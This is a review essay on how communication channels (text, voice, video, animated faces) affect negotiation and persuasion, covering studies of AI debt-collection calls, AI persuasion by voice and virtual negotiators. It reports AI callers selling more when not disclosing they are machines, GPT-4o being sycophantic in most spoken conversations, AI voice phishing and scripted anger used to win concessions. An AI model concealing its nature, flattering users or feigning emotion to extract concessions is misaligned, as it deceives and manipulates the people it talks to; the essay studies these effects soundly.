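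Drolet and Morris describe earlier experiments that suggest a reason. Competitive negotiators who could see each other tried to dominate, for example by staring. Those with a barrier between them looked at their papers instead and found better solutions. So moving a quarrel from email to a meeting room could easily make it worse.

### Who gets the larger share

A channel can increase the joint surplus without favouring either side. In the strike experiment, both sides gained from the shorter strike, but the final wage was nearly the same, at $10.53 an hour when they faced each other and $10.56 when they did not.

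The result may differ when one side has the stronger case. In the 1970s, the psychologists Ian Morley and Geoffrey Stephenson simulated bargaining between a union and management with a long relationship. According to Drolet and Morris's summary, negotiators in a strong position were more generous face to face than by telephone. If that holds generally, the side with the weaker case would do better in person than by telephone, and the stronger side would do worse.

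People may be more generous in person simply because the other party seems more real. In *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other*, Nadler and Shestowsky describe an experiment in which some people received $10 and could share it with a stranger who had lost theirs. They gave more if they had already drawn the stranger's number than if they were about to draw it, though either way they knew nothing about the person. Seeing the stranger's face could plausibly have a larger effect.

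This would help the side that most needs the other's generosity, which is not always the human in a negotiation with AI. Someone with a good alternative to the deal and a firm limit on what they will accept might concede more in a meeting than by text.

The pace of the exchange can also affect who gets more. Nadler and Shestowsky describe a study in which the seller of a car knew more about it than the buyer. Sellers who negotiated by instant messaging could use "fast talk" to get a better deal than the buyers. The same advantage did not help sellers who used email, because buyers could take their time over each reply.

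Both channels were text, so voices and faces did not cause the difference. The live conversation put the less informed side under pressure to answer at once. Telephone calls and meetings create the same pressure, so a person who knows less than the other side may be safer using written messages that don't need an immediate reply.

Results also depend on what each side can tell about the other. In Greenberg and Petrie's experiment, women earned 6.2% less than men ($16.78 compared with $17.88) when a voice, photo or video revealed their gender. In plain chat and with disguised voices, women and men earned the same. Women also earned less when a photo was added to the chat, which revealed gender without changing how people communicated, but that gap alone was too uncertain to be conclusive.

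Greenberg and Petrie attribute part of the gap to differences in honesty. When the channel revealed gender, women were more likely than men to tell the truth about their private value or cost, and men told larger lies.

The comparison between channels is less certain than the gender gap. After correcting for testing several hypotheses, a difference this large between channels that revealed gender and those that hid it would arise by chance about 15% of the time if revealing gender had no effect. Buyers earned about $2 more than sellers on average, although neither role had a built-in advantage. The label "buyer" therefore affected earnings more than gender or any change of channel did.

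Other experiments have had mixed results on which channel produces a more even split. Nadler and Shestowsky cite one in which negotiating by computer led to more equal splits than meeting in person, another in which email led to less equal ones, and a third that found no difference. These studies varied in their tasks and in how well the parties knew each other, so it would be unwise to expect one channel to favour the weaker side in every negotiation.

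### Rapport, and when it pays

The most consistent benefit of richer channels is that people enjoy them more. In Raveendhran and colleagues' first experiment, students rated their enjoyment on a scale from 1 to 7 at 5.9 by video and 5.0 by text. In the second, the ratings were 5.5 by video and 4.1 by text. People who used video also liked their partners more and were more eager to negotiate with them again.

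People negotiating by video also behaved more warmly than those who typed. Two coders who did not know what the researchers expected read the chat logs and video transcripts. In the first experiment, they found an explicit sign of cooperation, such as an offer to compromise, in 87% of video negotiations and 55% of typed ones. In the second, the figures were 90% and 14%. Typists in the second experiment were told to write as if they were sending email, which may be why so few of them made such remarks.

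Video users also felt much more able to read their partner's thoughts and emotions, with ratings of 4.7 against 2.9 in the second experiment. Nobody checked whether they were right, and any insight they had didn't earn them noticeably more points. A negotiator who leaves a meeting sure that she understood the other side therefore has some reason to doubt it.

Drolet and Morris make the best case that warmth helps negotiators. They define rapport as a state of shared interest and good feeling that develops as two people's expressions and movements become coordinated. To test its effect, they had 21 pairs of students who had never met spend about seven minutes talking about themselves and their time at Stanford. Eleven pairs sat facing each other, and ten talked by speakerphone from separate rooms.

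The students then went to separate rooms and played a game they had not known about. Each chose privately whether to cooperate or compete:

- If both cooperated, each got $6.
- If both competed, each got $3.
- If only one competed, that player got $9 and the other got $1.

Each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they compete. Both players cooperated in 64% of the pairs that had met in person and 20% of the pairs that had talked by speakerphone.

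That is seven of eleven pairs compared with two of ten. An exact test, which suits such a small sample, gives about an 8% chance of a gap at least this large if the channel made no difference. The result is suggestive, but the sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable.

Drolet and Morris also measured rapport by asking the students about it and by having two judges rate silent recordings of the conversations. Pairs with more rapport cooperated more, and once the researchers allowed for rapport, the channel no longer had a clear effect. Neither the students' general good mood nor their expectations of each other explained the result. However, the researchers did not assign rapport at random, so pairs of naturally cooperative people may have got on better.

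The game also shows that rapport can be risky. A person who trusts a pleasant stranger and cooperates gets $1 if the stranger decides to compete. Rapport raises the joint surplus when both sides feel it, but someone who can fake warmth could take a larger share, as Ava does to Caleb in *Ex Machina*.

Negotiators can have rapport without bargaining in person. In *Schmooze or Lose*, Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2002) compared email with meetings and found that email discouraged the exchange of personal information. People who used email also asked fewer clarifying questions, but they made more complex offers covering several issues at once, which helps negotiators find trades.

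In Drolet and Morris's second experiment, half the pairs had a short, personal telephone call before negotiating by email. They report that the rapport from this call lasted throughout the long email negotiation and led to better results. A lawyer could therefore call the other side to get acquainted and then work out the settlement in writing, where both sides can study the terms.

Several experiments found no such benefit. Nadler and Shestowsky list four in which negotiating through technology had no reliable effect on whether people found deals that served both sides well. They also cite evidence that meeting in person matters less when the parties already have a relationship. Long-time colleagues, for example, can tell without seeing each other that a short email isn't an insult.

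These results are easier to reconcile if rapport mainly helps people reach an agreement and does less to improve its terms. In the strike, every day without agreement cost both sides money, and seeing each other's faces helped. In the job negotiation, video pairs failed to reach a deal much less often, but those that reached one earned about the same. In Greenberg and Petrie's experiment, almost everyone agreed anyway, so rapport could do little to make agreement more likely. This is an interpretation of separate studies, none of which set out to test it.

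Rapport may help a human negotiator a great deal when a dispute is close to collapse, but very little in a routine sale. Its value also depends on whether the other side feels it too, and a person's warmth may have little effect on an AI opponent.

### Predicting the winner from the first few minutes

How people sound in a negotiation may also help predict how it will end. In 2007 Jared Curhan, who later helped to lead the MIT competition between AI negotiators, and the computer scientist Alex Pentland reported on a simulated job negotiation between a middle manager and a vice president. A computer measured features of their speech, such as how much each person talked, how much they varied their emphasis and how far they echoed each other's short responses. These features of the first five minutes accounted for about 30% of the variation in how well individuals did. The features associated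 with success differed between the manager and the vice president.

Heddaya and colleagues trained programs to predict which side had come out ahead in 119 house sales, using the words spoken in the negotiations. All the sales had ended above or below $230,000. When given only the start of the conversation, a simple program that counted types of words did better than a neural network. Successful sellers tended to ask questions early on, while successful buyers talked about their own concerns and used more negative language.

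Such findings may not work as advice, because something that predicts a result does not necessarily cause it. Suppose the man buying the bicycle needs it by Monday. Because he is in a hurry, he may speak quickly, agree with everything and pay £95. His voice would then predict the price without having affected it. Lessons in calm speech would not give him more time, although they might stop the seller from noticing his hurry.

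Cause and effect can also run the other way. A seller who hears a generous first offer may relax and start asking friendly questions. A program would learn that friendly questions go with high prices, even though the offer prompted the questions.

To measure the effect of a voice, an experimenter has to change it for some people at random and keep everything else the same. Greenberg and Petrie came close when they used software to raise the pitch of both sides' voices. Average earnings were almost the same, at $17.36 with disguised voices and $17.40 with natural ones. But whatever one side lost by sounding odd, the other would have gained, so the average would not show it. An experiment would need to alter only one side's voice to show whether the change costs that side money.

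Word choice is easier to test, and some tactics that work aloud may not depend on sound. Heddaya and colleagues cite research by Alice Lee and Daniel Ames on how buyers explain a low offer. "I can't pay more" was more effective than "it's not worth more" at changing sellers' views of what the buyer would pay. A buyer who says the first suggests a limit instead of starting an argument about the goods. Buyers can use this tactic, which Schelling would have recognised, as easily in text as in speech.

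### Does a voice or a face make a message more persuasive?

Persuasion involves no terms to settle, so a channel can affect the outcome only by changing how well people understand the message or what they think of the person delivering it. The psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly separated these two effects in experiments that presented the same message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape.

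In 1976 they reported that the best format depended on how hard the message was. A difficult message persuaded people more in writing, where they also understood it better. People understood an easy message equally well in every format, but video persuaded them most and writing least. These results fit Clark and Brennan's observation that listening may lose its advantage over reading when the matter is complicated.

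Their 1983 experiments instead varied how likeable the speaker was. Likeable speakers were more persuasive on tape than in writing, while unlikeable speakers were more persuasive in writing. Hearing or seeing someone apparently draws attention to the person as well as the argument.

Video seems to be only slightly more persuasive than text, on average, for political messages. Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues reported in 2021 on two experiments with 7,609 Americans, some of whom watched a video while others read an account of it. The viewers were more likely to believe that the events had really happened, but their attitudes moved only slightly more than the readers' did.

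A voice can do more to improve the listener's opinion of the speaker. Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley reported in 2017 that people who heard an opponent explain a political view judged that person more thoughtful and more human than people who read the same words did. Raveendhran and colleagues cite related research by Schroeder and Epley as a reason to expect better relations by video. Respecting an opponent's mind doesn't mean accepting her conclusion, but it might keep a negotiation going.

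All of these experiments used one-way messages. Erik Santoro and colleagues studied real conversations in a field experiment published in 2025. Nearly 1,500 people talked by video with trained canvassers about immigrants living in the United States without authorisation. The researchers varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement.

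The story changed attitudes, and some of the change lasted at least five weeks. Careful listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive, which suggests that a good listener still needs something persuasive to say. Every conversation took place by video, so the experiment can't show whether the story would have worked as well by text.

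## AI that speaks: telephone calls and voice conversations

Some companies used AI to telephone customers well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Two studies of such calls compare human and AI callers on the same task, with real customers and real money. But the AI callers were early systems built for tightly structured calls, so the results are a poor guide to the voice systems of 2026.

### Collecting late payments

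*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to young consumers online, mostly at 24% annual interest. When a borrower misses a monthly payment, the company sends reminders for a day and then starts telephoning. It has used AI for some of these calls since 2018. The study covers debts that became overdue between April 2021 and late 2022.

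The AI checked that it had reached the borrower, stated the overdue amount and usually asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and answered from a script. A borrower who asked for an extension could have until the end of the day at most. If a reply fitted no category, perhaps because the borrower was yelling, the AI moved to its closing words. Borrowers could easily tell that its synthetic voice wasn't human.

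Human callers had templates too, but they could depart from them, and they earned more if they collected more.

The company ran a randomised experiment as part of its routine. Each month it randomly picked 10% of the larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these from day 2 after the due date. AI handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and human callers took over on day 6.

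Choi and colleagues also compared borrowers just above and just below a company cutoff, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a borrower had 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, AI kept the case almost permanently. People took over larger debts by day 6 at the latest. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a sudden change in repayment at 300 yuan is probably due to whether AI or a person made the calls.

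The table shows how much less the company collected when AI made the calls, in percentage points of the overdue amount. The measure gives slightly less weight to later payments.

| Days after the due date | AI until day 5, then people | AI throughout (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | 0.7 | 5 |

In the randomised experiment, the AI's shortfall reached 12 points on day 5 and had fallen to 2 points five days after people took over. People clearly did better than this AI on this task.

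The figures for small debts are harder to interpret. The first probably understates the difference, because AI still handled about 80% of the debts just above the cutoff on days 2 and 3. The later ones partly reflect greater effort by human callers, who phoned borrowers two to four times as often as AI did during the first 25 days. They also called more of the borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, which puts social pressure on borrowers to pay.

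These differences in effort explain less of the result in the randomised experiment. People made 29% more calls than AI on day 2, but Choi and colleagues estimate that AI's longer gaps between calls account for only 1.7 of the 8.8 points it lost that day. In April 2022 the company stopped all calls to emergency contacts before day 5, but AI still collected 9.4 points less than people by day 4.

### Why a promise to a person was worth more

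Choi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the first call each borrower answered on day 2. About the same share of AI and human calls ended within ten seconds, so borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI immediately. But AI calls lasted 28 seconds on average, and human calls lasted about half a minute longer after adjusting for the time of day. Borrowers who spoke to AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

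Borrowers were also less likely to keep promises they made to AI. By the end of the day, those who had promised a person they would pay were 20 percentage points more likely to have done so than those who had promised AI, even though human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day and AI counted only promises to pay the same day. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine, or find it less unpleasant to let one down.

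The strength of the promises seems to matter more than their number. Among borrowers who spoke to AI, those who promised were 13 points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. Suppose AI had obtained as many promises as people did, but of its usual strength:

- extra promises: 21 points
- extra payments: 0.21 × 13 ≈ 3 points, out of a gap of 18

Even if each extra promise had been as strong as one made to a person, where the difference was 25 points, the gain would have been only about 5 points. This estimate is rough because borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to pay may have been more willing to promise.

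Human callers could also offer more. A borrower whose wages would arrive the next morning could reach an agreement with a person, but the AI wasn't allowed to wait that long. A typed chatbot with the same rules would have had the same problem, so some of the human callers' advantage may have nothing to do with voice.

Choi and colleagues cite research by Christine Laudenbach and Stephan Siegel, who found that telephone calls from human bank agents got more late borrowers to pay than mailed reminders did. Agents with likeable voices did especially well.

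### A year later

Human callers did not fully recover what AI had failed to collect in those first four days. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 0.7 points less than those called only by humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by humans, 60% missed their next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 points higher among those AI had called first.

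Choi and colleagues think AI may have alienated these borrowers from the company. To see whether any poor start does lasting harm, they looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person. Weekend callers collected 1.5 points less on the first day and inexperienced callers 1.1 points less, but these differences soon disappeared. Both losses were far smaller than AI's, though, so it isn't surprising that they faded. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same damage.

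The later missed payments have another possible explanation. When a borrower was late again, the company usually started with the same kind of caller as before, so borrowers whom AI had called first could expect AI again. They may have learned that its calls were easy to ignore.

The company upgraded its AI five times during the study, mainly to improve how well it recognised and understood speech. The clearest improvement added 3 points to what the AI had collected by day 5, but the gap with people stayed wide, so understanding speech better was evidently not enough. A large language model might do better because it can respond to excuses that aren't in a script, but the company's upgrades did not test that.

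Even when human callers outperform AI, they aren't always the better choice for the company once their pay is counted. When Choi and colleagues subtracted that pay, AI's shortfall on small debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months.

### Selling loans with and without saying who is calling

An earlier experiment on sales calls had a very different result. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) used data on more than 6,200 people who received highly structured calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). Choi and colleagues describe the product as an attractive offer to renew a loan.

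When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the machine identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Put as round numbers, for every 100 sales by proficient workers:

- the undisclosed machine made about 100
- inexperienced workers made about 25
- the machine that identified itself first made about 20

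Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The fall in sales therefore seems to come from what customers believed about the caller. Sales fell less when customers learned later in the call that the caller was a machine, and when they had dealt with AI before.

This may help to explain the debt collectors' success. Borrowers in that study could hear that the caller was a machine, so every AI call in effect began with a disclosure. But the tasks also differed. A customer may want to renew a loan on good terms anyway, while paying an overdue bill is unpleasant and carries a sense of moral duty. Neither study varied both the task and whether the customer knew the caller was a machine, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

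If the main reason is that customers know when a caller is AI, people owe some of their edge in these calls to being human rather than to speaking well. They would not have had that part of the edge in Hackenburg and colleagues' typed conversations, where nobody revealed which persuaders were AI. The edge may also have shrunk since 2019, because experience with AI softened customers' reactions and far more people now have that experience.

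Newer AI voices are harder to recognise. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a test in which people listened to human and AI voices. They identified the most convincing AI voice, from a company called Sesame, as AI only 66.3% of the time. People who often used AI were no better at spotting AI voices than those who never did. The claim in the post's title would matter more for negotiation if true, because people would have no advantage over AI on the telephone even in a task that depends on winning trust. It needs support from a published experiment before anyone relies on it.

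Human callers could also suffer if people can't tell them from machines. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may come to assume every caller is a machine. Debtors would then lose the sense of obligation that now makes their promises to a human collector more reliable than promises to a machine, even if the collector sounded the same as today.

### Interviews and appointments

Two more recent field projects use AI voice agents for tasks other than persuasion. The first, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), reports that job applicants were 12% more likely to receive an offer if AI interviewed them. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI interviews were more consistent than human ones but still adapted to what each applicant said, and collected more information relevant to hiring.

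That skill would help a negotiator too. But unlike a job applicant, who has good reason to answer fully, someone buying a bicycle has good reason to hide how much he would pay.

People may also hold back because they are speaking rather than typing. According to MSI's *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a short research summary, people prefer to share information by voice with a human but by text with an AI, because text seems more authentic for a machine. If so, giving an AI negotiator a voice might make the other side less open. The job interviews suggest that people can overcome this reluctance when talking is in their interest.

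The second project is a trial that Grabe and Lübke registered in November 2025 (*Justification for AI Use*, 2025). An agent based on a large language model telephones people to arrange appointments for a technology company. In some calls, its introduction includes a sentence justifying the use of AI. Both versions use AI, so the trial can show whether the justification improves the conversation but not whether a human caller would do better.

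### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

A laboratory experiment gives a better idea of what a language model can do by voice. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They analysed 616 participants, who answered that question before and after the conversation on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far").

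The software randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. In two groups, the AI had instructions to support one side or the other and to maintain that position "if tenable". In a third, it had no assigned position. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to an AI. The AI had no instructions to persuade anyone in any of the groups.

The conversations used full-duplex speech, in which either side can interrupt the other. This took three programs working in sequence:

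1. One program turned the participant's speech into text.
2. GPT-4o read the text and wrote a reply of no more than 125 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model works with. This is usually a little under 100 words.
3. Another program read the reply aloud, under instructions to sound cheerful and positive.

The system was set to wait 0.4 seconds before replying and to stop talking once it had heard 0.2 seconds of speech. Participants could therefore interrupt an argument they were tired of, which they could not do with a message that arrives complete. But GPT-4o received only a transcript, as Project Debater did in 2019, so it could not hear whether someone sounded hesitant or annoyed.

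Conversations averaged 10.4 minutes and 1,310 words, or about 126 words a minute for both sides together. Greenberg and Petrie's pairs of people bargained by video at almost exactly the same rate. AI communicated at a human pace when it spoke, rather than sending pages of text almost instantly as it does in a typed chat.

Even so, it changed people's opinions. The table shows the shifts relative to the control group, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

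| What the AI was told to support | Shift on the 11-point scale | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −1.27 to −0.65 |
| No position | −0.37 | −0.64 to −0.10 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 |

The largest shift by voice would be 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues' models achieved 8.3 points by text when told only to be as persuasive as possible. The two experiments also differed in their topics, questions and instructions, so these figures don't show that voice works slightly better.

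Frantzi and colleagues emphasise that AI was more effective when it argued for feminism. They suggest that GPT-4o leans that way already, since it moved opinions in that direction even without a position to defend. A different comparison makes the two instructions look much more alike. Taking the conversation with no assigned position as the starting point:

- "not far enough" moved opinions by −0.96 − (−0.37) = −0.59
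- "too far" moved them by 0.38 − (−0.37) = +0.75

So each instruction changed the outcome by a similar amount, but from a starting point that already favoured feminism. This supports the idea that the model has a default leaning, but gives less support to the idea that telling it to argue against that leaning has little effect.

GPT-4o did argue differently for the two positions. Frantzi and colleagues had another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify what GPT-4o did in each transcript, after checking Gemini's judgements against a person's. GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It also hedged and changed the subject more often in the second case.

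The biggest difference was in how the AI responded to people who disagreed. It addressed their stated reasons in 83% of cases when defending feminism, but in only 25% when arguing that feminism had gone too far. These patterns fit the finding from text conversations that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. But the amount of evidence was not randomly assigned, and good arguments for one side may be easier to find.

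### Being agreeable did not change minds

GPT-4o was also very agreeable. Gemini classified it as sycophantic in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the group, meaning that it flattered people or softened its disagreement until it barely challenged them. People who encountered this behaviour felt that the AI agreed with them more, were in a better mood afterwards and rated the conversation as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other participants' did.

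Santoro and colleagues found a similar result with human canvassers, whose careful listening made people like them but did not make their stories more persuasive. In both cases, people's feelings about a conversation were a poor guide to how much it changed their views. Participants in all the AI groups found the conversation about equally persuasive, although their opinions changed by quite different amounts.

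The evidence on agreeableness is thin, however, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations with AI were not sycophantic, judging by the reported percentages. The estimated effect of agreeableness on opinion was −0.05, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44. That range includes an effect as large as that of arguing that feminism had gone too far.

Using voice also made the experiment harder to run. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 (29%) dropped out or were excluded. Of those 254, 147 had opened the program for talking to AI, but 92 of them never had a conversation. Frantzi and colleagues mostly blame technical problems. The difference in dropout rates between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064), so the groups may not have remained perfectly comparable.

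The experiment shows that an AI can change people's opinions in a spoken conversation of about ten minutes without being told to persuade. Frantzi and colleagues write that the persuasive effects known from text persist in voice, which is fair if they mean only that speech also has some effect. The experiment had no human persuader and no group that typed, so it can't show whether AI is still more persuasive than people when it speaks, or whether it is less persuasive in speech than in text.

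It also used a model that OpenAI has since retired, and the participants gave their second opinion right after talking. Full-duplex speech has become an ordinary consumer product, and Frantzi and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT-Live as one example.

### The same AI by voice and by text

The most direct way to isolate the effect of the channel is to give people the same AI with the same instructions and randomly assign them to talk or type. Frantzi and colleagues say that evidence comparing the persuasiveness of voice agents with that of text agents or people is sparse.

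They cite one experiment that did compare text and voice agents, by Hilde Voorveld and colleagues (2025). According to its title, people found the agent more humanlike, felt that it treated them more personally and liked the brand better when its prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) matched the structure of the information. This would mean stressing the words that give new information in a sentence. If that is right, two voice versions of the same AI could differ in how well they sell a brand, and the result of comparing voice with text might depend on which voice the experimenter picked.

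*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer to comparing opinion change in the two channels. In the standard text group, 32 people discussed set propositions with a language model over four turns. Another 106 people chose their own propositions and typed for two to ten turns. The audio group had 24 people, whose conversations also lasted four turns. In every group, opinions moved significantly more than in a control group that discussed other topics with the AI.

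These tests don't compare audio with text. The study had 171 people, leaving only nine for the control group if nobody took part twice, so any estimate of the difference between audio and text would be very uncertain. A larger effect in one group could also come from differences between the people in each group.

The audio conversations also included text. Participants recorded clips of up to 30 seconds and heard the AI's voice, but they could see a transcript throughout, so they could look back at its argument as readers can. They also spoke in turns, so they couldn't interrupt the AI as Frantzi and colleagues' participants could. If this kind of audio were found to be as persuasive as text, the result might not hold for an ordinary telephone call, where a listener who misses a figure has to ask for it again.

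## AI with a face or a body

On the telephone, an AI has a voice but no face, and it can't see the person it is talking to. An animated character or a robot body can give it a face, and a camera can give it sight. It can have one without the other. For example, an animated character can smile at a customer even if the program has no camera to detect whether the customer smiles back. The best-known negotiation experiments in this area have tested only the effects of a face.

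Jonathan Gratch, Celso de Melo and Peter Carnevale, at the University of Southern California, ran many of these tests. They used virtual humans, which are computer-drawn characters with moving faces, years before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. The characters followed scripts and had no visual input, so the tests measured how people respond to a machine's face.

### Conceding to an angry computer

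The idea came from research on how people respond to emotion in an opponent they believe is human. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, found that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, because they used the emotion to guess the other side's limit. A buyer who sees that a £90 offer has angered the seller may conclude that she won't accept anything close to it.

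De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, tested whether this still works when people know they are facing a computer. They had 150 students each sell a batch of mobile phones to a computer agent, negotiating over the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. The best possible deal earned the student 760 points, and failing to reach a deal earned none. More points meant a better chance of winning $100.

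The agent made everyone the same six offers, whose value to the student rose from 110 to 285 points. Three seconds after the student's first, third and fifth offers, it expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, regardless of how generous the offer was. It used typed remarks with some students and facial expressions with others. The table shows how many points the students' demands fell between the first round and the last.

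| Agent's emotion | In text | In its face | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 44 | 55 | 48 |
| None | 111 | 91 | 100 |
| Angry | 180 | 128 | 151 |

Students conceded about three times as much to the angry agent as to the happy one, but the difference between each of these agents and the unemotional one could have been chance (p = 0.16 for the angry agent). The face did not work noticeably better than text.

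These averages leave out 24 students who reached a deal before the last round. De Melo and colleagues followed earlier studies in excluding them because they thought these students probably weren't taking the task seriously. However, each group began with 24 to 27 students, and the group that saw a happy face ended with 16, so at least a third of that group settled early. At most two students did so in the group that saw an unemotional face. A smile may have helped to close deals, which would not show up in a measure of concessions in the last round.

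### The same face with a person behind it

In a later experiment, reported in *Agent or Avatar?*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch repeated the phone sale but told some students that another participant controlled the face on the screen. In fact, the same script controlled every face. To make the story believable, the software started pairs of students at the same time, as if they were about to negotiate with each other.

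| Who students thought they faced | Points conceded to a neutral face | Points conceded to an angry face | Gain from anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 102 | 287 | 185 |
| A computer | 157 | 167 | 10 |

Anger won large concessions when students believed they were negotiating with a person, and almost none when they believed it was a computer. The analysis covered only 72 students, and de Melo and colleagues tested the two cases separately. Finding a clear effect in one case and none in the other does not show that the effects differ. From their figures, the difference between the two effects is about 176 points, with a standard error of about 74. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time, so the students' beliefs probably mattered.

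The paper's other experiment is less convincing. Students played 20 rounds of a cooperate-or-compete game like the one Drolet and Morris used. Some characters smiled when both sides cooperated and looked regretful after exploiting the student, while others did the reverse. The friendlier expressions raised cooperation from 55% to 73% with a supposed person and from 54% to 64% with a supposed computer. De Melo and colleagues take this as further evidence that expressions matter more when people think a human is behind them. But the two increases differ by only 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12.

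An angry face can also backfire. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* (Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014), people who attached moral significance to what they were negotiating over conceded less to an angry face and more to a sad one. *Are AI Negotiators Effective?* (Hale, 2025) describes thousands of role-played disputes between a buyer and an online seller, in which some pairs answered anger with anger until they walked away. *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the expressions suggested an intention to compete, people cooperated as little with a supposed person as with a supposed computer.

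### What an AI would have to do with a camera

The man buying the bicycle might glance at the clock when the seller mentions Sunday. For a camera to help an AI selling the bicycle for her, the AI would have to notice the glance, work out that he is in a hurry and not just bored, and use this before the conversation moved on, perhaps by holding its price.

De Melo and colleagues' agents did none of this, because a timer set off their expressions. In Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations, GPT-4o worked from a transcript. Hale, a doctoral student in Gratch's laboratory, wrote in March 2025 that it was still an open question whether AI would detect hesitation or implicit signals. Newer systems may be better at detecting them, but testing only what they can see would not show that they get better deals.

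A responsive face is not evidence that an AI can see. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that adds an animated character to a commercial voice AI. The software controls the character using features of the AI's own speech, so the face moves convincingly whether or not the AI can detect what the listener is doing.

Speed is less of an obstacle for words, since Frantzi and colleagues' system already replied at a conversational pace. Reacting to a frown mid-sentence is harder, because the AI would have to interpret it and change what it was saying while still talking.

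The hardest part may be drawing a true conclusion, because a face may not contain the information that a negotiator wants.

### How little a face reveals about lying

People are bad at detecting lies by watching the speaker. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, partly because they tended to believe what they heard.

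| What people could see or hear | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% |
| Sound without picture | 53.0% |
| Both | 54.0% |

Experiments that compared these media directly also found that people were worst at detecting lies when they watched silent video. Those who read a transcript did about as well as those who had sound, with or without a picture. When people could see only the speaker's face, their judgements were no better than chance. Meeting in person therefore seems to give a negotiator little extra help in catching a lie.

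Watching a speaker can even mislead. On silent video, viewers judged 47% of statements true when the speaker had a strong reason to want to be believed, compared with 54% for other speakers. The speakers with a strong reason did not sound less honest. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people look for signs of a guilty conscience, which a nervous but truthful person also shows. A buyer who badly needs the bicycle but can't pay more than £85 might look like a liar when he says so.

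Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that experienced judges did no better than others. The highest individual score was about 75%, but with so many participants, someone could have scored that high by guessing. People were right 56% of the time if they had seen the speaker before and 52% if they hadn't. The typical statement lasted less than a minute, whereas a negotiator can ask more questions or check a claim.

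An AI would not need to be very good at spotting lies by sight to do it better than people. But if the visible signs of lying are weak, better cameras will not strengthen them, and Ava's confidence in reading Caleb in *Ex Machina* would be unjustified. People hoping to read an AI opponent's face are even worse off, because it shows whatever expression the software produces.

### One reply, two labels

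Warmth seems more likely than lie detection to give humans an advantage. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the warmth people feel from a reply depends on who they think wrote it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. The researchers labelled some replies as coming from a person and others as coming from an AI.

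In one of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. Across the studies, people rated replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive than those labelled as AI, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most when the reply expressed shared feelings and care. People rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

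The effect is moderate. In the study with the 60-second wait, the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person in the human-label group would give a higher rating than one in the AI-label group about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study with 272 people and a different AI model, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The replication was a class project and was not peer reviewed. Its written summary gives different averages from its statistical output, but both show the same pattern.

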